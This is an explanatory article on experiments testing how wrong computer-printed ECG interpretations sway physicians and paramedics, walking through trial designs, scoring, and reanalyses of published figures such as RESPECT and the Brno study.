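# Experiments that test how wrong computer statements change physicians' reading of electrocardiograms

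## How the experiments work

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the skin. For the standard 12-lead version, a nurse or technician attaches four electrodes to the limbs and six to the chest. The machine measures the voltage between different sites, or combinations of sites, and draws twelve traces, called leads, that show the same heartbeats from different directions. In each beat, a small bump called the P wave marks the activation of the upper chambers. A sharp spike called the QRS complex marks the activation of the main pumping chambers, and the T wave marks their recovery. Doctors judge the rhythm from the spacing of these waves and look for signs of damage in their shape. In an emergency, they pay close attention to the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. If it is higher than usual in certain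 leads, the patient may have an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that requires doctors to reopen an artery urgently.

Most machines also print a diagnosis on the tracing. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement from three American heart organisations, describes how the software produces it. The software filters the signal, finds the heartbeats and forms an average or median beat for each lead. It then locates the start and end of each wave, measures heights and durations, and passes the measurements to a diagnostic program. Some of these programs apply fixed rules, such as a threshold for the width of the QRS complex. Others use a database of documented cases to estimate the probability of a diagnosis. The printout shows the measurements beside the computer statement,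 such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal ECG". American machines produce more than 100 million such interpretations a year, according to *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018).

Computers read most normal tracings correctly, as Smulyan notes, and their statements save physicians time. Some errors arise before the software analyzes the recording, from muscle tremor or swapped cables. Kligfield and colleagues report that misplaced chest electrodes can alter the computer statement in up to 6% of recordings. They also cite an older European comparison in which 15 programs classified a median of 91.3% of tracings correctly, against 96.0% for cardiologists. They recommend that a physician "overread" every computer report, which means reading the tracing personally and then confirming or correcting the statement. A decade later, *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017), a review in a leading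 cardiology journal, still described this check by an experienced reader as essential.

Doctors fairly often fail to correct the software's errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) examined Swedish primary care records of 988 patients whom software had diagnosed with one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients were given anticoagulants without a proper reason. These drugs prevent clots but raise the risk of bleeding.

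Those 36 cases may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, such as accepting a printed "atrial fibrillation" against the evidence of the tracing, from errors of omission, such as overlooking a heart attack because the printout reads "normal ECG". In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automated aids in general and found the bias in both experts and novices. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

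The Swedish records cannot settle whether automation bias was at work, though. A doctor who let "atrial fibrillation" stand may have deferred to the printout, or may have studied an irregular trace and reached the same wrong conclusion alone. To tell these apart, someone has to find out how doctors read the same tracing when the statement is hidden. A small set of experiments, many of them from before 2020, does this. Clinicians read tracings with no computer statement, with a correct one or with a wrong one, and the experimenters compare the answers. (Not every experiment includes all three conditions.)

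### From tracing to score

*The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation* (Pilbery, Teare and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial known as RESPECT. British paramedics, not physicians, read the electrocardiograms, but the trial is a good example to work through because the paper describes each step unusually fully.

The experimenters first chose the tracings. This choice affects the result, because printed statements will change the answers little if every reader recognises the pattern at a glance. Pilbery and colleagues used 48 ECGs recorded outside hospital, each showing either a STEMI or a pattern that resembles one.

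They then needed a reference reading, the expert interpretation against which to score the answers. Two senior emergency doctors judged each tracing independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, describes an experiment at University Hospital Brno that relied on the consensus of three cardiologists. Expert consensus is the usual standard, but it is imperfect. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, a review by Salerno and colleagues (2003), found substantial disagreement among cardiologists. If the reference reading is mistaken, a reader who correctly agrees with the supposedly wrong statement is marked wrong. Pilbery and colleagues would have preferred confirmation by angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, but patients whose tracing only resembles a STEMI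 should not normally undergo it.

Experimenters can invent the wrong statements, as Novotny and colleagues did, or look for tracings that real software got wrong, as Pilbery and colleagues did. Inventing statements gives experimenters more control, because they can show the same tracing with a correct statement to one reader and a wrong one to another. But an invented error may be one that no real software would make, so it may be easier or harder to spot than the errors doctors see at work.

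Using real machine errors avoids that problem, but each tracing then has a statement that is either always right or always wrong, and the tracings that software misreads may also be harder for people. In RESPECT, when all statements were hidden, paramedics answered correctly in 84% of readings where the software had been right and 77% where it had been wrong. Anyone who compared accuracy under correct statements with accuracy under wrong ones would mistake part of this difference in difficulty for an effect of the statements. The safe comparison is between readings of the same tracings with and without their statements.

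Pilbery and colleagues made a second copy of every ECG and removed the message from it. A website then showed each paramedic 12 of the 48 tracings, chosen at random: three real STEMIs that the software had recognised, three that it had missed, three look-alikes that it had correctly dismissed and three that it had labelled as STEMI. Half the messages were therefore wrong, a far higher proportion than the European comparison would suggest for ordinary use. The order of the tracings was also random, as was whether each one appeared with its message.

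The paramedics saw each tracing for at most 60 seconds while deciding whether it showed a STEMI. Yes-or-no answers like these are easy to score. The Brno fellows wrote their diagnoses, so two cardiologists there had to grade every answer on a four-step scale from correct to "dangerously incorrect". Graders have to decide how much credit a nearly right answer deserves, and how strict they are affects every accuracy figure in the paper. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises investigators, in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), to fix the scoring process before the study starts. That guidance covers software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, but the same problem arises with written diagnoses.

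### Separate groups, or the same readers twice

The simplest way to assign conditions is to split the readers into groups. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents, who are doctors in specialist training, a single tracing, either with a wrong computer statement or without one. Nobody saw the tracing twice, so memory could not affect the results. The weakness of this design is that one group may happen to include more good ECG readers, which would be mixed up with the effect of the statement. Only a large number of participants makes this unlikely. Southern and Arnsten also acknowledge the limitation of using a single tracing, since another tracing with a different error might have produced a different result.

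In a crossover design, each reader works under more than one condition and is compared with himself or herself, so differences in skill between readers largely cancel out. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) explains that a crossover can in theory match the precision of a separate-groups trial with half the participants, and that it usually needs even fewer because two measurements on one person tend to differ less than measurements on two people. This is a strong advantage for studies that have to recruit busy doctors.

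The drawback of having physicians read the same tracing twice is that the first reading can affect the second. Readers may have become quicker or better with practice, which statisticians call a period effect. They may also remember the tracing and the statement they saw with it, which is a form of carryover. Experimenters have two main ways to limit these effects.

In a counterbalanced experiment, half the readers start with the statement and half without it, so that practice helps both conditions equally. RESPECT randomised the order for each tracing. When a wrong message appeared in the first session, paramedics read the tracing correctly only without it in 65 pairs of readings and only with it in 29. When the message appeared in the second session, the counts were 63 and 48. The message did harm in both orders, but it looked much less harmful in the second session. Pilbery and colleagues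 found no statistically significant period or carryover effect, so this difference may be due to chance. An experiment that used only one order could not have detected it.

Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, used only one order of conditions. Their 892 participants, from students to cardiology fellows, read 30 tracings unaided and then the same 30, reshuffled, with the computer report. Accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points and reading time fell by 52 seconds per tracing. The computer report surely explains some of this change, but participants were also seeing the tracings for the second time, and the design cannot separate the two effects. This problem seems especially serious for the drop in reading time. The flaw is common. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance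 literature*, examined 68 radiology experiments in which memory could distort the results and found that 22 had counterbalanced the order and 14 had shown the conditions in the same order to every reader.

The other defence is a washout interval, a gap long enough for readers to forget. Researchers have to judge how long that is. Haygood and colleagues cite studies in which people recognised medical images only slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to days, and one in which 50 days removed all conscious memory of them. The median gap in their own sample was 14 days, the same as in RESPECT. The Brno fellows waited four weeks between phases, which is the minimum the FDA recommends. Among experiments with newer machine-learning aids, *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (2023) found washouts as short as two to six hours and as long as two months. It also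 cautions that people remember difficult cases longest. This is a problem for these experiments because the tracings that software misreads tend to be difficult.

Counterbalancing does not remove every kind of carryover. A doctor who first sees a tracing with a wrong "atrial fibrillation" statement may still remember the statement when reading the tracing without it. A doctor who reads the bare tracing first may remember their own answer and stick to it when the wrong statement appears. Both effects would make the two readings more alike, so the statement would seem less influential than it is. A longer gap between sessions helps, but more participants drop out. In RESPECT, 205 paramedics finished the first session and 150 the second, and a reader who misses either session provides no comparison between the two conditions.

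### What the experimenters count

Four quantities describe the results. The gain is the number of percentage points by which accuracy rises when readers see a correct computer statement, compared with reading the same tracings without it. The loss is the number by which accuracy falls when they see a wrong statement. Agreement with a wrong statement is the share of readings that give the same wrong answer as the computer. Excess agreement is that share minus the share of readings that contain the same error when the statement is hidden. The more often the software is wrong, the less the gains make up for the losses.

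Raw agreement is the easiest of the four measures to quote and to misuse. In an invented example, 100 doctors each read one tracing twice, in counterbalanced order and with a long gap between readings. The reference reading is a normal rhythm with frequent early beats, and the computer statement is "atrial fibrillation". The doctors' answers were as follows.

| Doctor's answer | Statement hidden | Statement shown |
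|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm with early beats (correct) | 62 | 48 |
| Atrial fibrillation (the computer's error) | 18 | 40 |
| Some other wrong answer | 20 | 12 |

When physicians can see the computer's statement, 40 of the 100 readings agree with its error. When they can't, 18 readings contain the same error, because irregular rhythms are easy to confuse. The effect of the statement is therefore the excess agreement, 40 − 18 = 22 percentage points, rather than the full 40.

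The loss is smaller again, at 62 − 48 = 14 points. The other 8 points of excess agreement come from the bottom row, where a net eight readings moved from some other wrong answer to the computer's wrong answer. Those readings would have been wrong anyway, so the change did not reduce accuracy, although one wrong diagnosis can be much more dangerous for the patient than another. Loss measures only the drop in accuracy, so excess agreement comes closer to measuring how much the statement influenced the doctors.

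When a question allows only two answers, loss and excess agreement are equal, because there is only one way to be wrong. In RESPECT, which is such a case, 261 of 900 readings (29%) agreed with the computer's error when the wrong messages were shown, and 210 of 900 (23%) contained the same error when they were hidden. Both measures are therefore 5.7 points, and about four fifths of the raw agreement would have occurred without any message.

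Even excess agreement is a net figure. In 128 of those 900 pairs, the physician was right only when the wrong message was hidden, and in 77, only when it was visible. The wrong message probably didn't help in those 77 cases, since people who read a hard tracing twice sometimes change their minds, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The measure of the message's influence is therefore the difference between 128 and 77, not the 128 alone.

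### Odds ratios and repeated readings

Many of these papers report an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the invented example, they are 62 to 38, or 1.63, with the statement hidden and 48 to 52, or 0.92, with it shown. The odds ratio is the odds with the statement shown divided by the odds with it hidden, or about 0.57. A ratio below 1 means that readers did worse with the statement, a ratio above 1 means that they did better, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In this example the odds fell by 43%, but accuracy fell by less, from 62% to 48%, which is 14 points or a little under a quarter of its starting value.

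In a crossover, the odds ratio can also be calculated from each reader's paired answers. Pairs in which the reader was right both times or wrong both times don't show the direction of the effect, so this method leaves them out. It divides the number of pairs that were right only with the message by the number that were right only without it. For correct messages in RESPECT, those numbers were 80 and 53, so the odds ratio is 80/53, or 1.51. For wrong messages it is 77/128, or 0.60. Had Pilbery and colleagues ignored the pairing and used the overall totals, the same answers would have yielded 1.28 and 0.75. Anyone comparing odds ratios from different experiments should therefore check which kind each paper used, though differences in percentage points are easier to compare across experiments.

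In a 2003 trial in Pittsburgh, 30 residents each read 23 tracings, which produced 690 readings that were not independent of one another. Answers from the same doctor tend to be alike because a good reader is usually right, and answers to the same tracing tend to be alike because an easy tracing is easy for nearly everyone. Standard statistical tests assume that readings are independent, so they can make a result look more certain than it is.

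The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It runs from 0, when two readings by the same person are no more alike than readings by two different people, to 1, when they are always alike. If each reader contributes *m* readings and the intraclass correlation is *ρ*, dividing the total number of readings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* gives the number of independent readings that would estimate average accuracy equally well. For example, if ten doctors read ten tracings each and the correlation is 0.3, their 100 readings are as informative as about 27 independent ones. The formula accounts for only one source of resemblance at a time, and the shared tracings would reduce the figure further. A crossover loses less information because each reader's general ability cancels out, but it still loses some because people differ in how readily they follow a machine and some wrong statements are more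 believable than others.

Pilbery and colleagues adjusted their analysis for correlation within participants and within tracings. For correct messages, the intraclass correlation was substantial, at 0.33 for participants and 0.17 for tracings in the paper's abstract and slightly higher in its results section. Before the adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.51, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.07 to 2.14, which would pass as evidence of a benefit. After the adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.80 and the interval widened to 0.84 to 4.91, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or even slight harm. For wrong messages, the correlations were close to zero and the adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.60 (interval 0.45 to 0.80) to 0.58 (interval 0.41 to 0.81).

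The results from the same 150 paramedics gave decent evidence that wrong messages hurt their ECG reading, but much weaker evidence that correct messages helped. The unadjusted figures would have hidden this difference. Pilbery and colleagues criticize earlier studies of ECG reading for failing to allow for clustering. If an older paper treats every reading as independent, its confidence intervals are probably too narrow, but nobody can work out by how much without the original data.

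## How wrong statements change the findings physicians report

*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) reports one of the earliest of these trials, which recruited 40 family physicians and general internists from two large groups of clinics in and around Minneapolis and St. Paul, Minnesota. Each doctor read ten short patient descriptions, each with the patient's ECG, and reported a diagnostic impression. About half the doctors, chosen at random, received a computer report with each ECG, while the others received the same ECGs without one.

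Hillson and colleagues compared the physicians' answers with each patient's original clinical diagnosis, while RESPECT and the Brno experiment used expert readings of the tracing. The difference matters a little because a doctor who misreads an ECG may still get the diagnosis right from the patient's history.

Doctors with reports agreed with the clinical diagnoses more often than doctors without them. They also agreed more often with the reports that were wrong, and they spent 25% less time on each tracing. This time saving is more trustworthy than the 52 seconds that Kashou and colleagues measured, because nobody in Minnesota read a tracing twice, so practice cannot explain it. It is harder to say whether the saving is good, because the average over ten vignettes combines time saved by quickly confirming correct reports with time saved by accepting wrong reports without the check they needed.

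In a 2012 thesis on automation bias, Goddard gives the counts for the three vignettes with wrong reports, covering 21 doctors who saw the reports and 19 who did not.

| Vignette | Agreed with the error, report shown | Made the same error, no report | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 34 points |
| Second | 19 of 21 (90%) | 15 of 19 (79%) | 12 points |
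| Third | 20 of 21 (95%) | 17 of 19 (89%) | 6 points |
| All three | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 17 points |

Only the difference in the first vignette was statistically significant, but this does not establish that the other two wrong reports did no harm. In the third vignette, 17 of the 19 doctors without a report made the error anyway, so excess agreement could not have passed 11 points even if every doctor who saw the wrong report had accepted it.

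It seems fairer to compare the shares of doctors who avoided the error. Their share fell from 58% to 24% in the first vignette, from 21% to 10% in the second and from 11% to 5% in the third, so each wrong report cut it by a little more than half. Very few doctors avoided the error in the last two vignettes (four against two, and two against one), so the similarity may well be luck. Still, the data give no reason to think that the second and third reports were less persuasive than the first.

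Doctors readily make all three errors without help. Goddard also reports agreement with the computer over the whole trial, which was 52% for doctors with reports and 34% for those without. Agreement with the wrong reports was much higher, at 87% and 70%. If the other seven reports were all correct, agreement with them must have been only about 37% and 19%. The correct reports may have named less obvious conditions, or agreement may have been counted differently in the two sets of figures.

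Physicians may find it easier to reject a machine's error when it does not resemble a human one. Goddard describes a 1996 experiment by Kobayashi in which 16 radiologists used software to help them look for small growths on chest X-rays. The software's false alarms did not make their readings worse, probably because it mostly flagged spots that a radiologist would not have mistaken for a growth. The Minnesota trial included no wrong reports that were so unlike a human error, so it can't show how doctors respond to them.

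### Scoring single findings

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reported the Pittsburgh crossover trial with 30 internal medicine residents in their second or third year of training. The trial used 23 tracings, according to Novotny and colleagues.

Tsai and colleagues scored individual findings, such as the rhythm or a sign of an old heart attack, instead of whole tracings. The tracings had 54 findings in total, a little over two per tracing, and the software was wrong on 12.

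Scoring each finding separately gives credit for the rhythm to a resident who reads it correctly but misses the heart attack. However, a printout can be right about one finding and wrong about another, so a resident who notices a wrong statement may start to distrust the correct ones, and the effects of correct and wrong statements are then not fully separated. Findings on the same tracing are also not independent, since a resident who misjudges the rhythm is likely to misjudge whatever depends on it.

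In this crossover, each resident apparently read each finding only once, with the computer statement for about half of the findings and without it for the rest. Thirty residents reading 12 wrongly described findings once each would give 360 readings, and the results contain 180 with the statement and 180 without it. With this design, residents could not remember a tracing from an earlier session, which is the main worry about crossovers. However, there would be no way to compare how the same resident read the same finding with and without the statement.

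Accuracy changed as follows.

| Findings | Statement hidden | Statement shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 points |
| Software correct | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 points |
| Software wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.3 points |

The Pittsburgh residents scored 48.9% unaided. In a systematic review of 78 studies of ECG reading, summarised on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s website for clinicians, residents averaged 56% and practising physicians 69%. Their lower score in Pittsburgh may reflect hard tracings or strict marking as much as weak readers.

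Even when the printout gave the correct finding, the physicians failed to report it correctly in 32% of readings, so they were not simply copying the printout.

Unlike the paramedics in RESPECT, the Pittsburgh residents scored slightly higher without the computer's statements on what the software got wrong (56.7%) than on what it got right (53.1%). Harder findings therefore can't explain why the residents scored low when they saw wrong statements.

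### Why agreement rose so much more than accuracy fell

Tsai and colleagues report that residents' readings agreed with the wrong computer statements 34.6% of the time when the residents could not see the statements and 67.7% of the time when they could (p < 0.0001). Agreement rose by 33 points, but accuracy on the same findings fell by only 8 points.

Some readings changed from another wrong answer to the computer's wrong answer, as in the invented example of the 100 doctors, but this is only part of the explanation. When residents saw the wrong statements, 48.3% of their readings were correct. A correct reading cannot agree with a wrong statement, so at most 51.7% of the readings could have contained the computer's error. The 67.7% must therefore be a percentage of something smaller than the full set of readings.

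The numbers fit if it is a percentage of the wrong answers. Residents gave 93 wrong answers when they saw the statements, and 63 out of 93 is 67.7%. They gave 78 wrong answers when they did not, and 27 out of 78 is 34.6%. Both figures match to the decimal place, which would be quite a coincidence if the percentages meant something else. On this reconstruction, the 180 readings in each condition divide like this:

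| Resident's answer | Statement hidden | Statement shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 102 | 87 |
| The computer's error | 27 | 63 |
| Some other wrong answer | 51 | 30 |

Agreement with the wrong statements rose from 15% to 35% of all readings, so the excess agreement was 20 percentage points, not 33. When physicians could see the statements, 36 more readings contained the computer's error. On net, 15 of these replaced correct answers and 21 replaced other wrong answers. Only the 15 that replaced correct answers lowered accuracy, and they account for the published loss of 8.3 points (15 of 180 readings).

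The chance that a resident will go along with a wrong statement is 35%, though the 67.7% is easily mistaken for it.

Twenty points is still a large effect, close to the 17 points in the three Minnesota vignettes and well above the 5.7 points in RESPECT. The form of the question may explain the gap. Paramedics in RESPECT only had to decide whether a tracing showed a STEMI, whereas doctors in the two American trials had to come up with findings or diagnoses themselves. An open question leaves more readers without an answer of their own, and a printed statement gives them one. But the three trials also differed in their readers, tracings and software, so this is only a guess.

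The reconstructed table also shows how much correct and wrong computer statements changed residents' answers, which is not clear from the published percentages. Correct statements raised the share of answers that matched the computer's by 15 percentage points, from 53.1% to 68.1%, and wrong statements raised it by 20 points, from 15% to 35%.

That comparison makes the wrong statements look more persuasive than the correct ones because more than half of the residents' unaided answers already matched the correct statements and could not move toward them. Among the answers that would otherwise have differed from the computer's, a net 32% moved to a correct statement and a net 24% moved to a wrong one. The residents may have been able to tell correct statements from wrong ones to some degree, but not very well, and the difference between 32% and 24% is small enough to be due to chance.

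These are all net figures, and unlike RESPECT, neither American trial collected the paired answers needed to break them down. Goddard considers the clearest measure of automation bias to be "negative consultations", in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

In a 1999 trial by Friedman, which Goddard also covers, 216 doctors and medical students worked on difficult cases before and after consulting a general diagnostic program. After consulting it, they added the correct diagnosis to their list of possibilities in 12.0% of cases and dropped it in 6.0%, a net improvement of 5.9 percentage points.

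### Whether accuracy really fell

The 8-point loss in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.131), but it is still weak evidence that wrong statements reduced accuracy rather than had no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts as though all readings were independent, runs from a 19-point loss to a 2-point gain. If wrong and correct statements were equally common, a 19-point loss would more than cancel the gain from correct ones.

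The trial was too small to settle the question. It would have needed about 560 readings in each condition, three times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 8 points. It would have needed still more if each resident's answers tended to be alike.

The evidence that the statements influenced residents is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced accuracy. On the same rough calculation, the interval for the 20 points of excess agreement runs from 11 to 29. The influence can be clear while the loss of accuracy is not, because more than half of the shift was from one wrong answer to another. Still, accuracy would be unaffected only if all of the additional errors came from readings that were already wrong, which seems unlikely. RESPECT had five times as many readings under wrong messages, and it found a loss of accuracy that chance does not easily explain.

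More residents would have made the estimate more precise, but only for these 12 errors. Software makes many other mistakes, and one or two very believable or very implausible statements can shift the average of only 12. A larger trial would have needed more wrong statements as well as more readers.

Goddard combined the results of several small trials. The search returned 13,821 papers, of which 74 were relevant studies of how people use automated advice in medicine, aviation and other fields. Only four were similar enough to pool. Three were ECG experiments (the Minnesota and Pittsburgh trials and the one by Southern and Arnsten), and the fourth tested whether nurses noticed errors in orders for children's drug infusions. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which Goddard interprets as a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong.

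The direction of this result is believable, but the 26% figure is of little use because it combines different measures from the trials. For Minnesota, Goddard counted answers that agreed with the computer's error. For Pittsburgh, Goddard used all wrong answers, whether or not they matched the computer's, which gave 93 against 78, a risk ratio of 1.19. Counting only answers that agreed with the computer's error would have given 63 against 27, a ratio of 2.33.

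The interval is also too narrow. The analysis treats three answers from one Minnesota doctor as if they came from three doctors. It also seems to have counted each resident in Southern and Arnsten's study twice, since it enters 112 and 98 observations for groups of 56 and 49 residents.

Even a sound risk ratio would be hard to apply elsewhere, because the number of extra errors it implies depends on how common the error is without the advice. In Minnesota, 70% of unaided readings contained the error, so a ratio of 1.24 meant 17 more errors per 100 readings. For an error in only 10% of unaided readings, the same ratio would mean between two and three more per 100.

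### The findings missing from both groups

In the Pittsburgh results, unaided residents correctly reported 53.1% of findings where the software was right and 56.7% where it was wrong, but only 48.9% of all findings. Because the overall figure is lower than both of the others, it must include other findings, on which the residents did much worse.

Accuracy was 48.9% without the statements and 55.4% with them. If the software had been right on the 42 findings it did not get wrong, accuracy would have been about 54% and 64%.

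The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many findings are missing. If half the residents read each finding in each condition, there were 810 readings per condition, and only certain whole numbers of correct answers round to the percentages in the paper. Those numbers imply that the software was right on 24 to 33 findings, which leaves 9 to 18 that belong to neither group. Residents reported only 23% to 38% of these remaining findings correctly without help.

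These were most likely findings missing from the printout, though the printout may have described some of them vaguely or only partly correctly. An omission can mislead readers even though it gives them nothing false to agree with. A resident who sees two findings on the printout may confirm both and stop looking for a third. Neither the agreement figures nor the 8-point loss would include this error of omission.

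The totals can't show whether this happened. When residents saw the printout, their accuracy on the missing findings could have changed by anywhere from about −4 to +5 points, depending on exactly how many findings were missing. Scoring against a list of findings may also miss false alarms, because there may be nowhere to mark an answer wrong if it isn't on the list.

The missing findings also make it unclear how often the software was wrong. Twelve errors in 54 findings is an error rate of 22%. If the printout did not mention the missing findings, it covered only 36 to 45 of the 54, and 27% to 33% of its statements were wrong. The overall improvement of 6.5 points is an average over correct statements, wrong statements and missing findings, weighted by how often each occurred in the 23 tracings.

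## How a single suggested diagnosis changes accuracy and confidence

The Pittsburgh trial had only 180 readings made with a wrong statement shown, too few to show whether accuracy fell. The experiment at University Hospital Brno had 1,500 such readings. Novotny and colleagues recruited 30 fellows, junior doctors in their third year of postgraduate training on average. Fifteen were training in cardiology and fifteen in other fields, such as haematology, oncology and gastroenterology. All worked regularly in the hospital's emergency department, so those outside cardiology also had practice with ECGs.

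The fellows read 100 tracings on paper, with no patient history and no time limit. Eleven were normal, and the rest showed common abnormalities, including atrial fibrillation or flutter (12 tracings), blocked conduction between the upper and lower chambers (11) and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle (10). Twenty-three of the 100 showed a life-threatening condition. For each tracing, the fellows rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10.

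Every fellow read the full set three times, for a total of 9,000 readings. In phase 1 the tracings carried no suggested diagnosis, and the fellows wrote their own. In phase 2 each tracing came with one suggestion, and half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The fellows either confirmed the suggestion or dismissed it and wrote their own diagnosis. In phase 3 each tracing came with four suggestions, exactly one of them correct, and the fellows had to pick one. Half the fellows began with phase 1 and half with phase 2, but phase 3 came last for everyone.

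On the four-step grading scale, an "almost correct" answer gave the essential diagnosis but missed a minor detail. For example, one tracing showed a heart attack together with a right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the heart's lower right chamber. Fellows who named only the heart attack were graded almost correct, while those who named only the block were graded dangerously incorrect because the patient might not have received urgent treatment.

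### What the published drops compare

In phase 2, the cardiology fellows confirmed 89.6% of the correct proposals and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other fellows confirmed 87.5% of the correct proposals and 42.3% of the wrong ones. Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, reanalysed the 9,000 readings and reported that when the proposal was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others.

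These apparent losses are hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis. Novotny and colleagues had used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how each condition changed the odds of a correct answer while holding the fellows' specialty, experience and confidence constant. Compared with a wrong proposal, the odds ratio was 1.40 for no proposal, 4.43 for four proposals and 10.87 for a single correct one, the figure that also appears in the abstract. Compared with no proposal, the odds ratio for a single correct one is 10.87/1.40, or 7.8.

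Suppose fellows read half of the tracings correctly without help, so their odds of a correct reading are 1. A wrong proposal lowers the odds to 1/1.40, or 0.71, which is an accuracy of 42%, a drop of 8 percentage points. A correct proposal raises the odds to 7.8, which is an accuracy of 89%, a gain of 39 points. A drop of 43 or 59 points is believable only as a difference like the one between 89% with a correct proposal and 42% with a wrong one.

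The abstract of a conference talk on the same data, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (April 2018), confirms this. Cardiology fellows were right in 84.86% of readings with a correct proposal and 41.66% of readings with a wrong one. For the other fellows the figures were 86.38% and 27.43%. The differences are exactly 43.20 and 58.95. So the published drops are percentage points, and they run from a correct proposal to a wrong one. (The relative falls would be 51% and 68%.)

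Calculating the actual loss requires the fellows' unaided accuracy. *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation by junior medical fellows* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2015) reports unaided scores for 15 cardiology fellows and 14 others on 100 tracings in 12 diagnostic categories. These scores almost certainly come from phase 1 of the same experiment, with one fellow missing.

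| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no proposal | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy with a correct proposal | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy with a wrong proposal | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| Gain | 36.0 points | 50.5 points |
| Loss | 7.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Published drop (gain plus loss) | 43.2 points | 59.0 points |

The odds ratio supports combining the two sources. Averaged over both groups, accuracy was 42.4% without a proposal and 34.5% with a wrong one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.39. This is very close to the regression's 1.40, which would be surprising if the 2015 scores came from a different experiment or used a looser definition of "correct".

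A wrong proposal therefore lowered the fellows' accuracy by 7 or 8 points, close to the 8 points in Pittsburgh, and more than four fifths of each published drop reflects the gain from correct proposals. The loss was statistically significant in both groups, unlike the one in Pittsburgh. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.40 runs from 1.23 to 1.60, but it is probably too narrow because the regression apparently treated all the readings as independent.

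The fellows accepted many more wrong diagnoses than a 7- or 8-point loss of accuracy would suggest because, as in Pittsburgh, they would have misread many of those electrocardiograms anyway. Nobody can calculate exactly how much the suggestions increased these errors, because neither team reports how often the fellows made the same errors without them. If that rate was 15%, as it was among the Pittsburgh residents, the increase was about 16 percentage points for the cardiology fellows and 27 for the others. Unaided readers may make invented errors less often than real software errors, in which case the increase was larger.

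### Confirming an answer is easier than writing one

The gain of 36 to 50 points is probably inflated, because fellows had to write a complete diagnosis to be scored "correct" in phase 1 but only had to confirm one in phase 2. A fellow who noticed the heart attack but overlooked the bundle branch block was scored "almost correct" in phase 1. In phase 2, the same fellow could be scored "correct" by confirming a proposal that named both. Some scores depended on finer distinctions, such as between "atrial-triggered ventricular pacing" (correct) and "ventricular pacing" (almost correct) for one patient with a pacemaker.

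Such near misses made up 21% of the unaided readings by cardiology fellows and 19% of those by the others. If they count as right, unaided accuracy rises to 70.1% for the cardiology fellows and 55.0% for the others. The gain from a correct proposal then shrinks to between 15 and 30 points for the cardiology fellows and between 31 and 45 for the others, depending on how many answers that fell short after a correct proposal were near misses. The benefit is still large, but for the cardiology fellows it may be less than half of what the stricter scoring shows.

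The answer format is less of a problem when interpreting the loss of accuracy, because a fellow who rejected a wrong proposal had to write a diagnosis, as in phase 1. Confirming a proposal takes less effort than writing a diagnosis, which may have encouraged some fellows to accept. But a doctor who checks a computer's reading at work has much the same choice between signing it and correcting it.

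### Whether the wrong proposals fell on harder tracings

The choice of tracings raises a more serious doubt about the loss. The unaided scores cover all 100 tracings, while each fellow's score under wrong proposals covers only 50. Novotny and colleagues do not explain how they chose which tracings would carry a wrong proposal, or whether the choice differed between fellows. If all the fellows saw wrong proposals on the same 50 tracings, and those were harder than the rest, then some of the apparent loss was due to the harder tracings and not to the wrong proposals.

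For example, the fellows might have scored 38.4% unaided on the tracings with wrong proposals and 46.4% on the others, which still averages 42.4%. The loss would then be 4 points instead of 8, and the gain 39 instead of 43. If the gap between the two halves were 16 points, there would be no loss. If the tracings with wrong proposals were the easier ones, the loss would be more than 8 points and the gain more than 43.

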